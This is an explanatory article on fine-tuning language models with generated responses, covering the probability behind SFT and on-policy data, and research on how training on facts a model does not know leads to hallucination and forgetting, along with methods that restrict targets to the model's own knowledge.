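# Fine-tuning language models on generated responses: how the quality and source of the responses affect the result

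## What does it mean to fine-tune a model on generated responses?

Fine-tuning on generated responses means continuing a language model's training on answers that a language model wrote. A developer collects prompts, has a model called the *generator* answer them, and then trains the *target model* to make those answers more likely. The generator may be the target model itself. The procedure is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which developers once ran mostly on answers from human writers. In the lecture *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, Lambert judges that generated answers have largely replaced human-written ones at this step.

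Generated responses are often *unlabelled*, meaning that no person has graded them and they have not been checked against a reference answer or by a program. It is not obvious what a model can learn from such responses, especially when it wrote them itself. The model learns from how they differ from the responses it would have produced anyway. Stating this precisely requires some probability.

### How a model produces a response

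A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it computes a score called a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. The probability of a whole response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

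Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To write a response, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats.

Developers usually adjust the probabilities before drawing a token, most often with a setting called temperature. *Beyond Human Data* (2023), a paper on self-training, gives the standard definition, which is to divide every logit by the temperature $T$ and then apply the softmax. Equivalently, and more easily by hand, one can raise each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescale the results to sum to 1 (*Ambient LLMs*, 2026). A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the tokens that were already likely, and higher ones make the probabilities more even.

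Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens at each step. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Even a top-p value of 0.95 can leave only one token to choose from at most steps. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) found in *Temperature, Not Knowledge* that when the small open model Qwen3-1.7B answered factual questions at that setting, one token held at least 95% of the probability at 73% of the steps.

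### What the training loss does

SFT adjusts the parameters to minimise a loss, which *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) writes out as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts and responses. The loss is large when the model gives the tokens of the training responses little probability. Training computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step the other way. In effect each step raises the probability of the next training token at every position, at the expense of the alternatives. Nothing in the formula refers to truth, and nothing in it refers to the author. A fluent falsehood counts exactly as much as a correct sentence of equal probability.

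Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, and is easier to read than the average itself. A model that gives every token of a text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4 on that text. Low perplexity means that the text is close to what the model would write itself.

To compare two whole distributions, researchers use the KL divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

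which is zero only when $q$ and $p$ agree, and which generally changes if they trade places. Let $q$ be the generator's distribution and $p$ the target model's. Lambert shows that the SFT loss on samples from $q$ equals the generator's own entropy (a measure of how spread out its answers are) plus $D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$. Since training the target model cannot change the generator's entropy, SFT minimises this second term, the *forward* KL divergence. It grows very large wherever the generator writes something that the target model considers nearly impossible, so the target model has to spread out until it covers everything the generator might write. The *reverse* KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$, takes its average over the target model's own responses. It penalises responses that the generator would be unlikely to give, and it lets the target model settle on part of the generator's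 range.

### Authorship, treatment and timing

Training responses differ in who wrote them and how they were processed afterwards, and these two differences are easy to confuse. The writer may be a person, a stronger model, a model of similar strength, or the target model itself. The response may then be filtered, rewritten, or left unchanged. If a developer replaces a model's own raw answers with a stronger model's answers, filtered for correctness, both the source and the processing have changed, so a better result doesn't show which change was responsible.

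A response is *on-policy* if it comes from the target model in its current state, and *off-policy* if it comes from anywhere else, including an earlier state of the same model. A batch of answers that the target model writes just before training is on-policy for the first training step and slightly off-policy for the second. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, sorts the field mainly by this distinction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) treats it as one of four separate choices, along with the teacher, the source of the text, and whether the student trains on the teacher's probabilities or only its words.

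The usual argument for on-policy data is that a model trained on another model's text only practises continuing that text, but in use it must continue its own, including its mistakes. Lambert uses a result from imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert's actions. If the learner errs at a rate $\epsilon$ on the expert's path, its total loss over $L$ steps on its own can grow as fast as $\epsilon L^2$. If the expert also corrects the learner along the learner's own path, the growth falls to $\epsilon L$. Lambert offers this as an analogy rather than a theorem about language models, because the next token is rarely simply right or wrong.

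### Why unaltered samples teach nothing on average

Suppose that a model trains on its own responses, drawn at temperature 1 with no truncation and no filter. The average gradient of the log-probability at the first step is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\right] = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0$$

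The first equality holds because the gradient of a log probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability. The probabilities then cancel, leaving the gradient of their sum, which is zero because the probabilities sum to 1 for any parameter values.

A model with two possible answers, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, shows why the balance holds. Training on a sample of A raises A's logit by 0.4, the distance from 0.6 to 1. Training on a sample of B lowers A's logit by 0.6. Samples of A are more frequent but move the logit less, so the effects cancel on average: $0.6 \times 0.4 - 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0$.

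If the responses come from some other distribution $q$, subtracting the zero above from the average gradient gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\right] = \sum_y \big(q(y) - p_\theta(y)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)$$

The training signal is the difference between the distribution the responses came from and the model's own distribution. *A Model Can Help Itself* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result for single tokens: the expected update to the logits is the sampling distribution minus the model's distribution, up to a constant. A signal therefore requires something that makes the two distributions differ, such as different sampling settings, a filter, extra information in the generator's prompt that the target model does not see, or the use of another model as the generator.

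Sampling from the two-answer model at temperature 0.5 squares its probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. The squares are 0.36 and 0.16, and dividing each by their sum, 0.52, gives targets of about 0.69 for A and 0.31 for B. If a filter rejects every B, the targets become 1 and 0.

| Source of the responses | Share of A | Share of B | Average first push on A's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered samples | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
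| Temperature 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | +0.09 |
| Top-k with k = 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Filter that rejects B | 1 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Filter that rejects A | 0 | 1 | −0.60 |

The third and fourth rows are identical for different reasons. Top-k sampling and low temperatures favour whichever answer was already most likely, so they make this model worse if B is correct. A filter can move the model towards B because it adds a judgement about the answers that the model's probabilities do not contain. Unlike in this example, a real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one question shifts the answers to others. Li and colleagues argue that this is how training on cooler samples could do more than a change of temperature would.

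The identity holds only on average and only for the first step. Ten samples from the two-answer model contain exactly six A's only about one time in four, and a single sample per question gives a target of 1 for the sampled answer and 0 for the other. Training on a finite sample therefore still changes the model, though in no consistent direction. After the first step, any stored responses come from an earlier version of the model, and a second pass over them moves the model towards those particular answers.

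Sumit and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 questions, trained it on its answers, and repeated the cycle for five rounds. With two training passes per round and sampling truncated at top-p 0.95, the average entropy of the model's token probabilities on its own answers fell by 60% between the first set of answers and the fifth, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). This concentration of probability on answers the model could already produce is called *sharpening*. With one pass and no truncation, entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 nats in the first set and 0.296 in the fifth. That setting was run only once, and the model's confidence on separate multiple-choice questions still drifted, so the model changed even though its entropy stayed flat. Most of the sharpening came from the second pass. A control run with two passes over half of the answers sharpened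 the model more than a single pass over all of them, though both took the same number of training steps.

### From distillation to current practice

Training one model on another's output predates modern chatbots. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described knowledge distillation, in which a small student model learns to match the full set of probabilities that a large teacher assigns. In 2016 Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush introduced a version for text that takes less compute. The teacher generates one likely response, and the student trains on it with the ordinary loss. As van Duijn and colleagues explain, training a student only on the teacher's text is plain SFT. This method let developers distill any model whose output they could read, including commercial models whose probabilities are private.

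Self-Instruct, a method that Yizhong Wang and colleagues published at the end of 2022, uses a model to generate new tasks as well as their answers, starting from a small set of human-written instructions. In March 2023, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. The data cost under $500. Lambert estimates that the Alpaca set has roughly 10 million tokens and that OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 set of reasoning problems, has about 10 billion. OpenThoughts 3 has only about 23 times as many prompts. Most of the growth in tokens came from longer responses, because reasoning models write out their working.

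By 2026, developers were also using generated responses in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models pre-trained partly on generated solutions to about 250 million mathematics problems. Its developers collected 1.2 trillion tokens of these solutions from two open models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. A filter removed unfinished and malformed text but did not check the answers. GPT-OSS then rewrote the Qwen solutions as study guides and dialogues, which added about 2 trillion tokens.

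NVIDIA filtered more heavily for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). For conversation, it sampled several answers per prompt from the model GLM-5 and kept the one ranked highest by a reward model, which is trained to score responses. For programming contests, it took reasoning samples from GPT-OSS-120B and discarded those that failed checks. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) mixed generated and human-written responses and trained on each dataset only about once to maintain entropy, which fits the findings on repeated passes.

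Several of these developers follow SFT with on-policy distillation, in which the target model writes the responses and a teacher model supplies probabilities for every token. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaced one of its reinforcement learning stages with on-policy distillation and used the reverse KL divergence to merge more than ten specialist models into one. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same step with twelve specialists.

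Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports using no responses from other developers' models. The company trained its model by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check, and collected the responses the model wrote along the way. It then used those responses to run SFT on an earlier checkpoint from before the reinforcement learning. *ACLArena* (2026) adds that Microsoft merged its specialist models in a similar way, and considers the approach simpler and more stable than on-policy distillation but weaker at correcting the model's own errors.

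About a million responses were enough for the earlier checkpoint to match the later model. Including responses that ended in a wrong answer worked about as well as using only correct ones. Microsoft AI had more than enough correct responses, however, and used only those. The identity helps explain why the wrong answers did so little harm. The generator had been through reinforcement learning and the target model had not, so their distributions already differed, and the responses carried a signal even before filtering.

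## What happens when the targets state facts the model does not know?

When another model writes the training responses, they differ from the target model's own responses partly because the generator knows facts that the target model does not. SFT raises the probability of stating those facts along with everything else in the response. The *knowledge mismatch hypothesis* holds that this teaches the target model to hallucinate, that is, to produce fluent but false statements. It also predicts that the target model will learn to withhold facts if it is trained to respond "I don't know" to questions whose answers it knows.

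### The origin of the hypothesis

An argument from 2021 concerned behaviour cloning, which means training a model to copy an expert's recorded actions. Suppose that the expert acts on information $h$ that the model does not have. The model can then learn only the overall distribution of the expert's actions $x$,

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Sampling from this sum is equivalent to drawing a value of $h$ from the model's own distribution over it, then acting as the expert would after observing that value. The model makes up the missing information and answers with the expert's confidence. For example, suppose each training answer names the birthplace of an obscure person. A model that lacks these facts can still lower its loss by learning how often each town occurs in the answers. When asked about another obscure person, it draws a town from that distribution and states it as confidently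 as the training answers do. If the expert has less information than the model, the model learns to act as though it lacked the extra information too.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied this reasoning to chat models in a 2023 talk. As The Decoder reported, he compared a pre-trained model to a graph of facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads answers off the graph. Training a model to give "Sci-Fi" as the genre of *Star Wars* teaches it to report what it has stored, provided it has stored the genre, but training it to give "Solo" as the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo teaches it to answer without a stored fact if it has never stored that title. Schulman predicted that small models trained on a larger model's output, as Alpaca was, would learn to hallucinate more.

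Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the talk's argument and limited it to questions that a model must answer from memory, as opposed to tasks such as summarising a supplied text or writing a story. A model trained on an answer it does not know may memorise that one question and answer, which does little harm or good, or it may generalise and learn to make answers up. Goldberg added that a public base model probably knows different facts from OpenAI's models, so training on their output would teach it both to invent answers and to withhold ones it knows. Goldberg proposed reinforcement learning as the remedy, because invented answers would eventually score badly.

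Readers raised two objections under Goldberg's notes. One reader cited a chart in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, in which models hallucinated less after SFT than before it, and less than models that had gone on to reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that SFT models hallucinated less than the reinforcement learning models only at the largest size. The second objection was that ordinary fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights, so it could add "Solo" to the graph, as pre-training would have done.

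### Training a small model on a larger model's knowledge

Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested Schulman's prediction on two early open models from Meta, LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B. Each model first answered the training questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with reference answers. If a model's response contained a reference answer, that answer became the target. Otherwise the target was "I don't know". The researchers then fine-tuned the 7B model on either its own targets or the 13B model's. Apart from a few errors in TriviaQA, every factual target was true, so the two sets differed only in which questions had a factual target and which had "I don't know".

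| Passes over the data | Wrong answers, 7B data | Wrong answers, 13B data | Accuracy when answering, 7B data | Accuracy when answering, 13B data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 675 | 1,168 | 91% | 88% |
| 2 | 1,072 | 1,546 | 87% | 84% |
| 3 | 704 | 1,459 | 91% | 84% |
| 4 | 643 | 2,150 | 92% | 79% |
| 5 | 426 | 1,134 | 94% | 87% |

On 17,524 test questions, the small model gave more wrong answers after every pass when trained on the 13B data than when trained on its own knowledge. The increase ranged from 44% to 234% and averaged 125%. After the fifth pass, the model trained on its own knowledge gave 6,614 correct and 426 wrong answers, an accuracy of about 94% on the questions it attempted. The model trained on the 13B data gave 7,475 correct and 1,134 wrong answers, an accuracy of about 87%. That is 861 more correct answers and 708 more wrong ones, so the larger model's data also led the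 small model to give more of the correct answers it already had.

Wee and Baghdadi mention a confound in the experiment. The 13B model got more of the training questions right, so its data contained fewer "I don't know" targets. A model trained on fewer refusals will probably refuse less, and the extra questions it attempts are likely to be those where its confidence is lowest. Wrong answers could therefore increase even if it made no difference which questions had refusals as targets. To isolate the effect of the mismatch, an experiment has to keep the number of refusals fixed and change only which questions get them.

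### How models answer unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, measured how familiar each TriviaQA question was to Llama 2 7B by sampling 12 answers and counting the wrong ones. They then trained three copies of the model. The first was trained on the correct answer to every question. The second was trained on the same data, but with "I don't know" in place of the answers to unfamiliar questions. The third was trained with the same number of "I don't know" targets, placed at random in the data.

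As test questions became less familiar, the first model gave more wrong answers and the second answered "I don't know" more often. The third refused at about the same rate whether or not it knew the answer. So it matters which training examples have refusals as targets, as well as how many do. This supports the mismatch hypothesis, but it does not show how much of the 125% increase came from mismatch, because Kang and colleagues did not use targets from a larger model.

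Their explanation is close to the birthplace example. For familiar training questions, the pre-trained model already links the question to the answer, and fine-tuning strengthens the link. For unfamiliar ones it has no link to build on, but it can still reduce its loss with a single response distribution for all of them:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}\big(P(y), s_i\big)$$

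Here $s_i$ is the target for question $i$, and $P(y)$ does not depend on the question. The SFT loss is lowest when $P(y)$ is the frequency of target $y$ among the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues called this a "blind guess" and predicted that models fall back on it when a new question is unfamiliar.

To test the prediction, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. The correct letters for the familiar training questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For the unfamiliar ones, half of the targets were B and half were C. The model favoured the right letter on familiar test questions, and moved towards an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar targets were instead spread evenly over all four letters, the model moved towards an even split over all four.

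Kang and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning, and their results qualify Goldberg's remedy. One reward gave 2 points for a correct answer and subtracted 3 for a wrong answer or an abstention. A random guess among four letters then scores $0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 3 = -1.75$ points on average, better than the −3 for abstaining, and the model learned to guess. When abstaining scored 0, it learned to abstain. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, criticises post-training in general for grading that penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error, which encourages guessing.

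### How unknown facts affect known ones

The experiments above mostly concern questions that the model could not have answered anyway. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked whether training on unknown facts also damages a model's knowledge of facts it already has. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short questions, such as "Where is Paris located?", from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from Wikidata. The targets were correct answers from Wikidata, not generated responses, but SFT treats a target the same way whatever its source.

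To find out what the model knew, the researchers asked it each question using ten different prompts, each containing four random worked examples. For each prompt, they collected one greedy answer (the most likely token at every step) and 16 answers sampled at temperature 0.5. They then sorted the questions into four grades.

| Grade | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
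| HighlyKnown | Always correct | Any result | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes correct | Any result | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never correct | Sometimes correct | 17% |
| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | 36% |

Gekhman and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed and varied the share of Unknown questions. The model learned the Unknown answers much more slowly than the others. After five to ten passes through the training set, when accuracy on separate development questions peaked, it had learned most of the known answers but few of the Unknown ones. Removing the Unknown questions from the training set made almost no difference to a model stopped at that point. After 50 passes, the model had learned all the training answers, and including the Unknown questions lowered its accuracy.

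A linear model described the relationship well, explaining 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

$N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of Known and Unknown training examples that the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. In a set that is half Known and half Unknown, learning all the Unknown answers should lower accuracy by $8.3 \times 0.5$, or about 4 points. Measured accuracy for that mixture fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes. The two coefficients may also explain the InstructGPT chart, because SFT can reduce errors overall if the model knows most of the targets and training stops early.

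The damage was largest when every training question was Unknown. Accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions, which the model had always answered correctly before, fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. Training only on HighlyKnown facts gave 40.5% accuracy on the full test set, compared with 43.6% for training only on MaybeKnown facts, because it did less to help the model recall facts it knew less firmly.

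Replacing the Unknown targets with "I don't know" removed most of the damage that appeared late in training. In the half-and-half mixture, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and this accuracy was the same after 50 passes. Over all test questions, the change cut wrong answers from 57% to about 22%, but correct answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%, because the model had learned to say "I don't know" to some questions it could answer. *KARL* (2026), a paper on teaching models to abstain, adds that such labels do not transfer well between models, because developers have to probe each model to find out what it knows.

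Gekhman and colleagues tested a single model, but later work supports their main result. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect by varying the share of known claims in otherwise identical data. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found it in several open models with up to 32 billion parameters.

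### A habit of guessing or interference between facts

There are two main explanations for why a model would lose facts it already had. The first is that SFT trains the model to answer every example whether or not it knows the answer, so it learns a general habit of answering without using its stored knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues lean towards this explanation because the harm spread to types of question that were absent from training. For example, learning unknown answers to "Where is this place located?" also reduced accuracy on questions such as "Who founded this company?". The second explanation is that new facts are stored in the same weights as old ones and disturb those that the model represents in a similar way.

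Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, ran experiments to separate the two. They trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, and kept other HighlyKnown facts out of training to measure forgetting. In the first pass or two over the data, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. When the model was trained without the Unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. In two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, final accuracy was 11 to 12 points lower after standard SFT than after training without the Unknown facts.

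These runs used standard SFT, which updated every weight. This is relevant to the second objection under Goldberg's notes. The reader was right that fine-tuning can store a new fact, but storing it caused the damage.

In their central experiment, Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on up to a million facts that assigned invented places to real countries. Some places had city-like names made by recombining pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both conditions. With a million city-like names, accuracy on held-out facts about real places fell by 39 points. With random identifiers, it fell by 0 to 4 points, regardless of the number of facts. This counts against the explanation that the model learns a general habit of guessing, which should do the same harm with either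 kind of name because the model knows neither. It also counts against a third explanation, that the model runs out of storage, since a million facts take up room whatever the names look like.

Two other sets of names, made by replacing one or two pieces of a city-like name with random tokens, gave intermediate results. The similarity figures below compare the model's internal representations of the invented names with those of real cities before fine-tuning. A value of 1 means they point in the same direction.

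| Names in 10,000 new facts | Similarity to real cities | Drop on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model's memory as a table that links a vector $k$ for each name to a vector $u$ for each answer. A training step on a new fact with answer $a$ changes the score of any answer $y$ for an old name by

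$$\Delta s_y(\text{old}) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The first product determines which answers gain, and the second how much of the change reaches the old name. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also moves Milan a little towards Greece. After enough such steps, Greece can overtake Italy. The account gives the right order for the four sets of names. It does not predict the size of the drops, which differ about fivefold while the similarities differ by a factor of 1.6.

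These results rule out a habit of guessing on every question, but a model could still learn to guess only when it sees a random identifier, which is easy to distinguish from a city. However, measurements inside the network favour interference as the explanation. While the model learned city-like names, its representations of the held-out places kept drifting, to about 11% from where they began. With random identifiers, the drift stopped at about 5%, and Kaplan and colleagues attribute this smaller drift to learning the question format.

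*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) provides independent support. The researchers trained small models from scratch on invented biographies, then fine-tuned them on new people. Recall of facts about the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns, which determine the words a model draws on for each prediction, hardly changed. A simple network without attention layers showed the same collapse. The researchers conclude that the damage occurs mainly in the feed-forward layers, where such models store associations between names and facts.

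Dang and colleagues found evidence to the contrary. They also used invented biographies, with four attributes per person, and replaced all the known facts about one attribute with unknown ones. Accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, and the model paid less attention to the person's name when answering. Penalizing changes to the attention layers' outputs reduced the damage. *PRISM* (2026) describes a similar 2024 finding by Gaurav Ghosal and colleagues that training on poorly stored facts suppressed subject-specific cues and led to generic but plausible answers. An answer that depends less on the name in the question resembles the blind guess that Kang and colleagues described.

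Dang and colleagues also showed that the damage is partly reversible. They trained a model on unknown facts and then on known ones, which made up the last 20% of the data. The model became almost as accurate as one trained only on known facts, but shuffling the same examples into the rest of the data helped less. Ending with known facts also improved recall of attributes that those examples did not cover. Relearning individual facts cannot explain that improvement, so the model must have still stored at least some of the old facts but stopped retrieving them.

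The disagreement over attention is unresolved. Kaplan and colleagues found that training only the feed-forward layers caused as much forgetting as training the whole model, which fits Zucchet and colleagues' account. But attention patterns can change even when the attention weights stay fixed, because the attention layers process the output of the feed-forward layers.

The two explanations may apply to different questions. If the model could never answer a question, whether it guesses or abstains depends largely on the targets it was trained on for other unfamiliar questions. For facts it once recalled reliably, the evidence for interference is stronger, though the recovery that Dang and colleagues observed suggests that changes in how the model retrieves facts also contribute.

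### Adding facts without losing others

If interference causes the forgetting, it should be possible to teach new facts while protecting the old ones. Kaplan and colleagues did this with a form of self-distillation. They trained the model for one pass on known facts so that it learned the question format, and then froze a copy as the teacher. Training continued on the full mixture with a second term in the loss:

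$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_\theta\big)$$

The second term compares the two models' token probabilities on the training text. The models start as copies, so the term has no effect at first. As the student's predictions move away from the teacher's, the term pulls them back, with a strength set by $\lambda$. The student learned 93.4% of the Unknown facts, compared with 94.6% under standard SFT, and its accuracy on the held-out facts fell only about 2 points from the peak.

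Penalising changes to the weights worked much less well than self-distillation. The best such method left held-out accuracy at 83%, compared with 91% for self-distillation, probably because a small change in the weights can still move probability from Italy to Greece. In the experiment with invented places, constraining the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position was enough, presumably because they include the competing answers. Constraining 76 random tokens gave no protection.

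Kaplan and colleagues suggest updating only the attention layers when developers do not need the model to learn the new facts. With this method, the model learned the question format but only 1% of the Unknown facts, and held-out accuracy stayed at 93%.

They also tried both methods on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, the kind of training data that Schulman had warned about. Under standard SFT, Qwen 2.5-1.5B's accuracy on held-out facts rose from 82% to 87% over three passes and then fell to 79.5% by the fifth. Most of that fall reversed the earlier gain, and the final score was only about six questions below the starting point on a 229-question test. Stopping early would have been difficult in practice, because a judge model preferred the responses from the fourth pass, when factual accuracy had already dropped to 80%.

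After self-distillation, the model scored 85% on the held-out facts. The judge preferred its responses to the reference answers 52% of the time, against 50.5% for standard SFT, a difference within the variation between runs. Training only the attention layers preserved slightly more of the facts (86%) but lowered the preference rate to 47%.

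## How can targets be confined to what the model knows?

Kaplan and colleagues changed the training procedure so that a model could learn new facts without losing old ones. A developer who only wants to teach a model how to answer can instead remove the new facts from the training responses. Becker and colleagues call this *knowledge-aligned SFT*.

Their definition splits each response $R$ to a prompt $P$ into atomic claims, short statements that a reader could check one at a time. Let $\mathcal{C}(R \mid P)$ be the claims that the model has to supply from memory because the prompt does not contain them, and let $\mathcal{K}(M)$ be everything the target model $M$ knows before SFT. A dataset is knowledge-aligned if

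$$\mathcal{C}(R \mid P) \subseteq \mathcal{K}(M) \quad \text{for every pair } (P, R)$$

The claims include knowledge that a response relies on but doesn't state. To write a haiku, for example, a model has to know that the form has three lines and a set number of syllables in each.

Under this definition, a response that repeats one of the model's own false beliefs is knowledge-aligned, but a response with a true claim that the model cannot recall is not. "I don't know" contains no claims, so a dataset of only refusals would satisfy the definition and produce a useless model. A fair test therefore has to count the correct statements a model still makes as well as its errors.

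Nobody can observe $\mathcal{K}(M)$ directly, so every method approximates it from the model's behaviour. One strategy is to let the model write the answer, on the assumption that it will mostly state things it knows. The other is to start from an existing response, estimate whether the model knows each claim, and remove the claims it seems not to know.

### Refusals as targets

The simplest approach treats a whole question as known or unknown and uses "I don't know" as the target for the unknown ones, as Wee and Baghdadi did. *R-Tuning* (2023) introduced this approach, and *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applied it to models that look up documents before answering.

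Meta used a version of this method on its Llama 3 models, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains. The developers took a passage from the pre-training data and had Llama 3 write a factual question about it. They then sampled several answers from Llama 3 and had it score each one for correctness against the passage and for informativeness. If the answers were consistently informative and wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal to serve as the target. The method needed no outside answer key because the passages came from the pre-training data. Meta also added a small set of labelled data on sensitive topics, where the pre-training text often contains contradictions or errors.

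Refusal labels go out of date as the model changes. *REIN* (2026) addresses this with reinforcement learning, sampling a fresh group of answers from the current model for each prompt. If at least one answer is correct, the method penalises the model for abstaining on that prompt. This requires a way to verify answers, which developers working with unlabelled responses do not have.

Refusing to answer makes sense for a trivia question, where the answer is a single fact. But a biography may contain thirty claims, and if the model can get twenty of them right, a refusal discards those twenty along with the rest.

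### Letting the model write the answer

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao et al., 2024) began with a pilot study in which Llama 2 7B wrote training biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with retrieved documents. The study measured accuracy with FActScore, the average percentage of a response's claims that a reference source supports. On separate test subjects, the original model scored 39.1 from memory and 55.4 with documents. After fine-tuning on the biographies written with documents, it scored 35.7, compared with 37.9 after fine-tuning on those written from memory. Accuracy was therefore lower after training on the more accurate text, though the difference was small and both fine-tuned models scored below the original.

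The difference was much larger with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Training the model to prefer the biographies written with documents over those written from memory reduced the score to 23.5, while training it to prefer the better of its own biographies over the worse raised the score to 41.6.

FLAME extends the idea to general instructions. A model first sorts the prompts by whether they call for facts. Prompts that don't, such as "Tell me a story about a pig who goes to the moon", keep their human-written responses. For each fact-seeking prompt, the method finds the five most similar prompts in the dataset and shows them, with their human answers, to the pre-trained model, which has not been through SFT and so needs examples to follow. The pre-trained model then writes ten responses, which replace the human one.

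With Llama 2 70B and 3,200 prompts from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, FLAME raised the biography score from 44.7 to 49.5. Errors per biography fell from 26.8 to 19.5, while correct facts fell only from 21.1 to 19.9. On general instructions, a judge model preferred its responses to those of standard SFT 51.2% of the time. This rate was 48.1% when the model trained only on its own responses, including for prompts that did not call for facts.

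FLAME treats everything the model writes as known, including anything it makes up. To address this, Becker and colleagues developed *Evidence Rewrite*, which asks the model to expand its own response. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, splits the longer response into claims and compares each one with five passages from Wikipedia. It then writes a new response from the supported claims, or a refusal if too few remain. Under this method, a claim counts as known if the model produced it and Wikipedia supports it. The new responses count as labelled, since a verifier has accepted every claim in them.

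### Estimating knowledge claim by claim

UNIT-cut, a method from 2025, measures the probability that the target model gives each claim in its context. It removes the claims below a threshold and keeps the rest of the original response. This takes little compute, but the probability also depends on a claim's wording and position, which have little to do with whether the model knows it.

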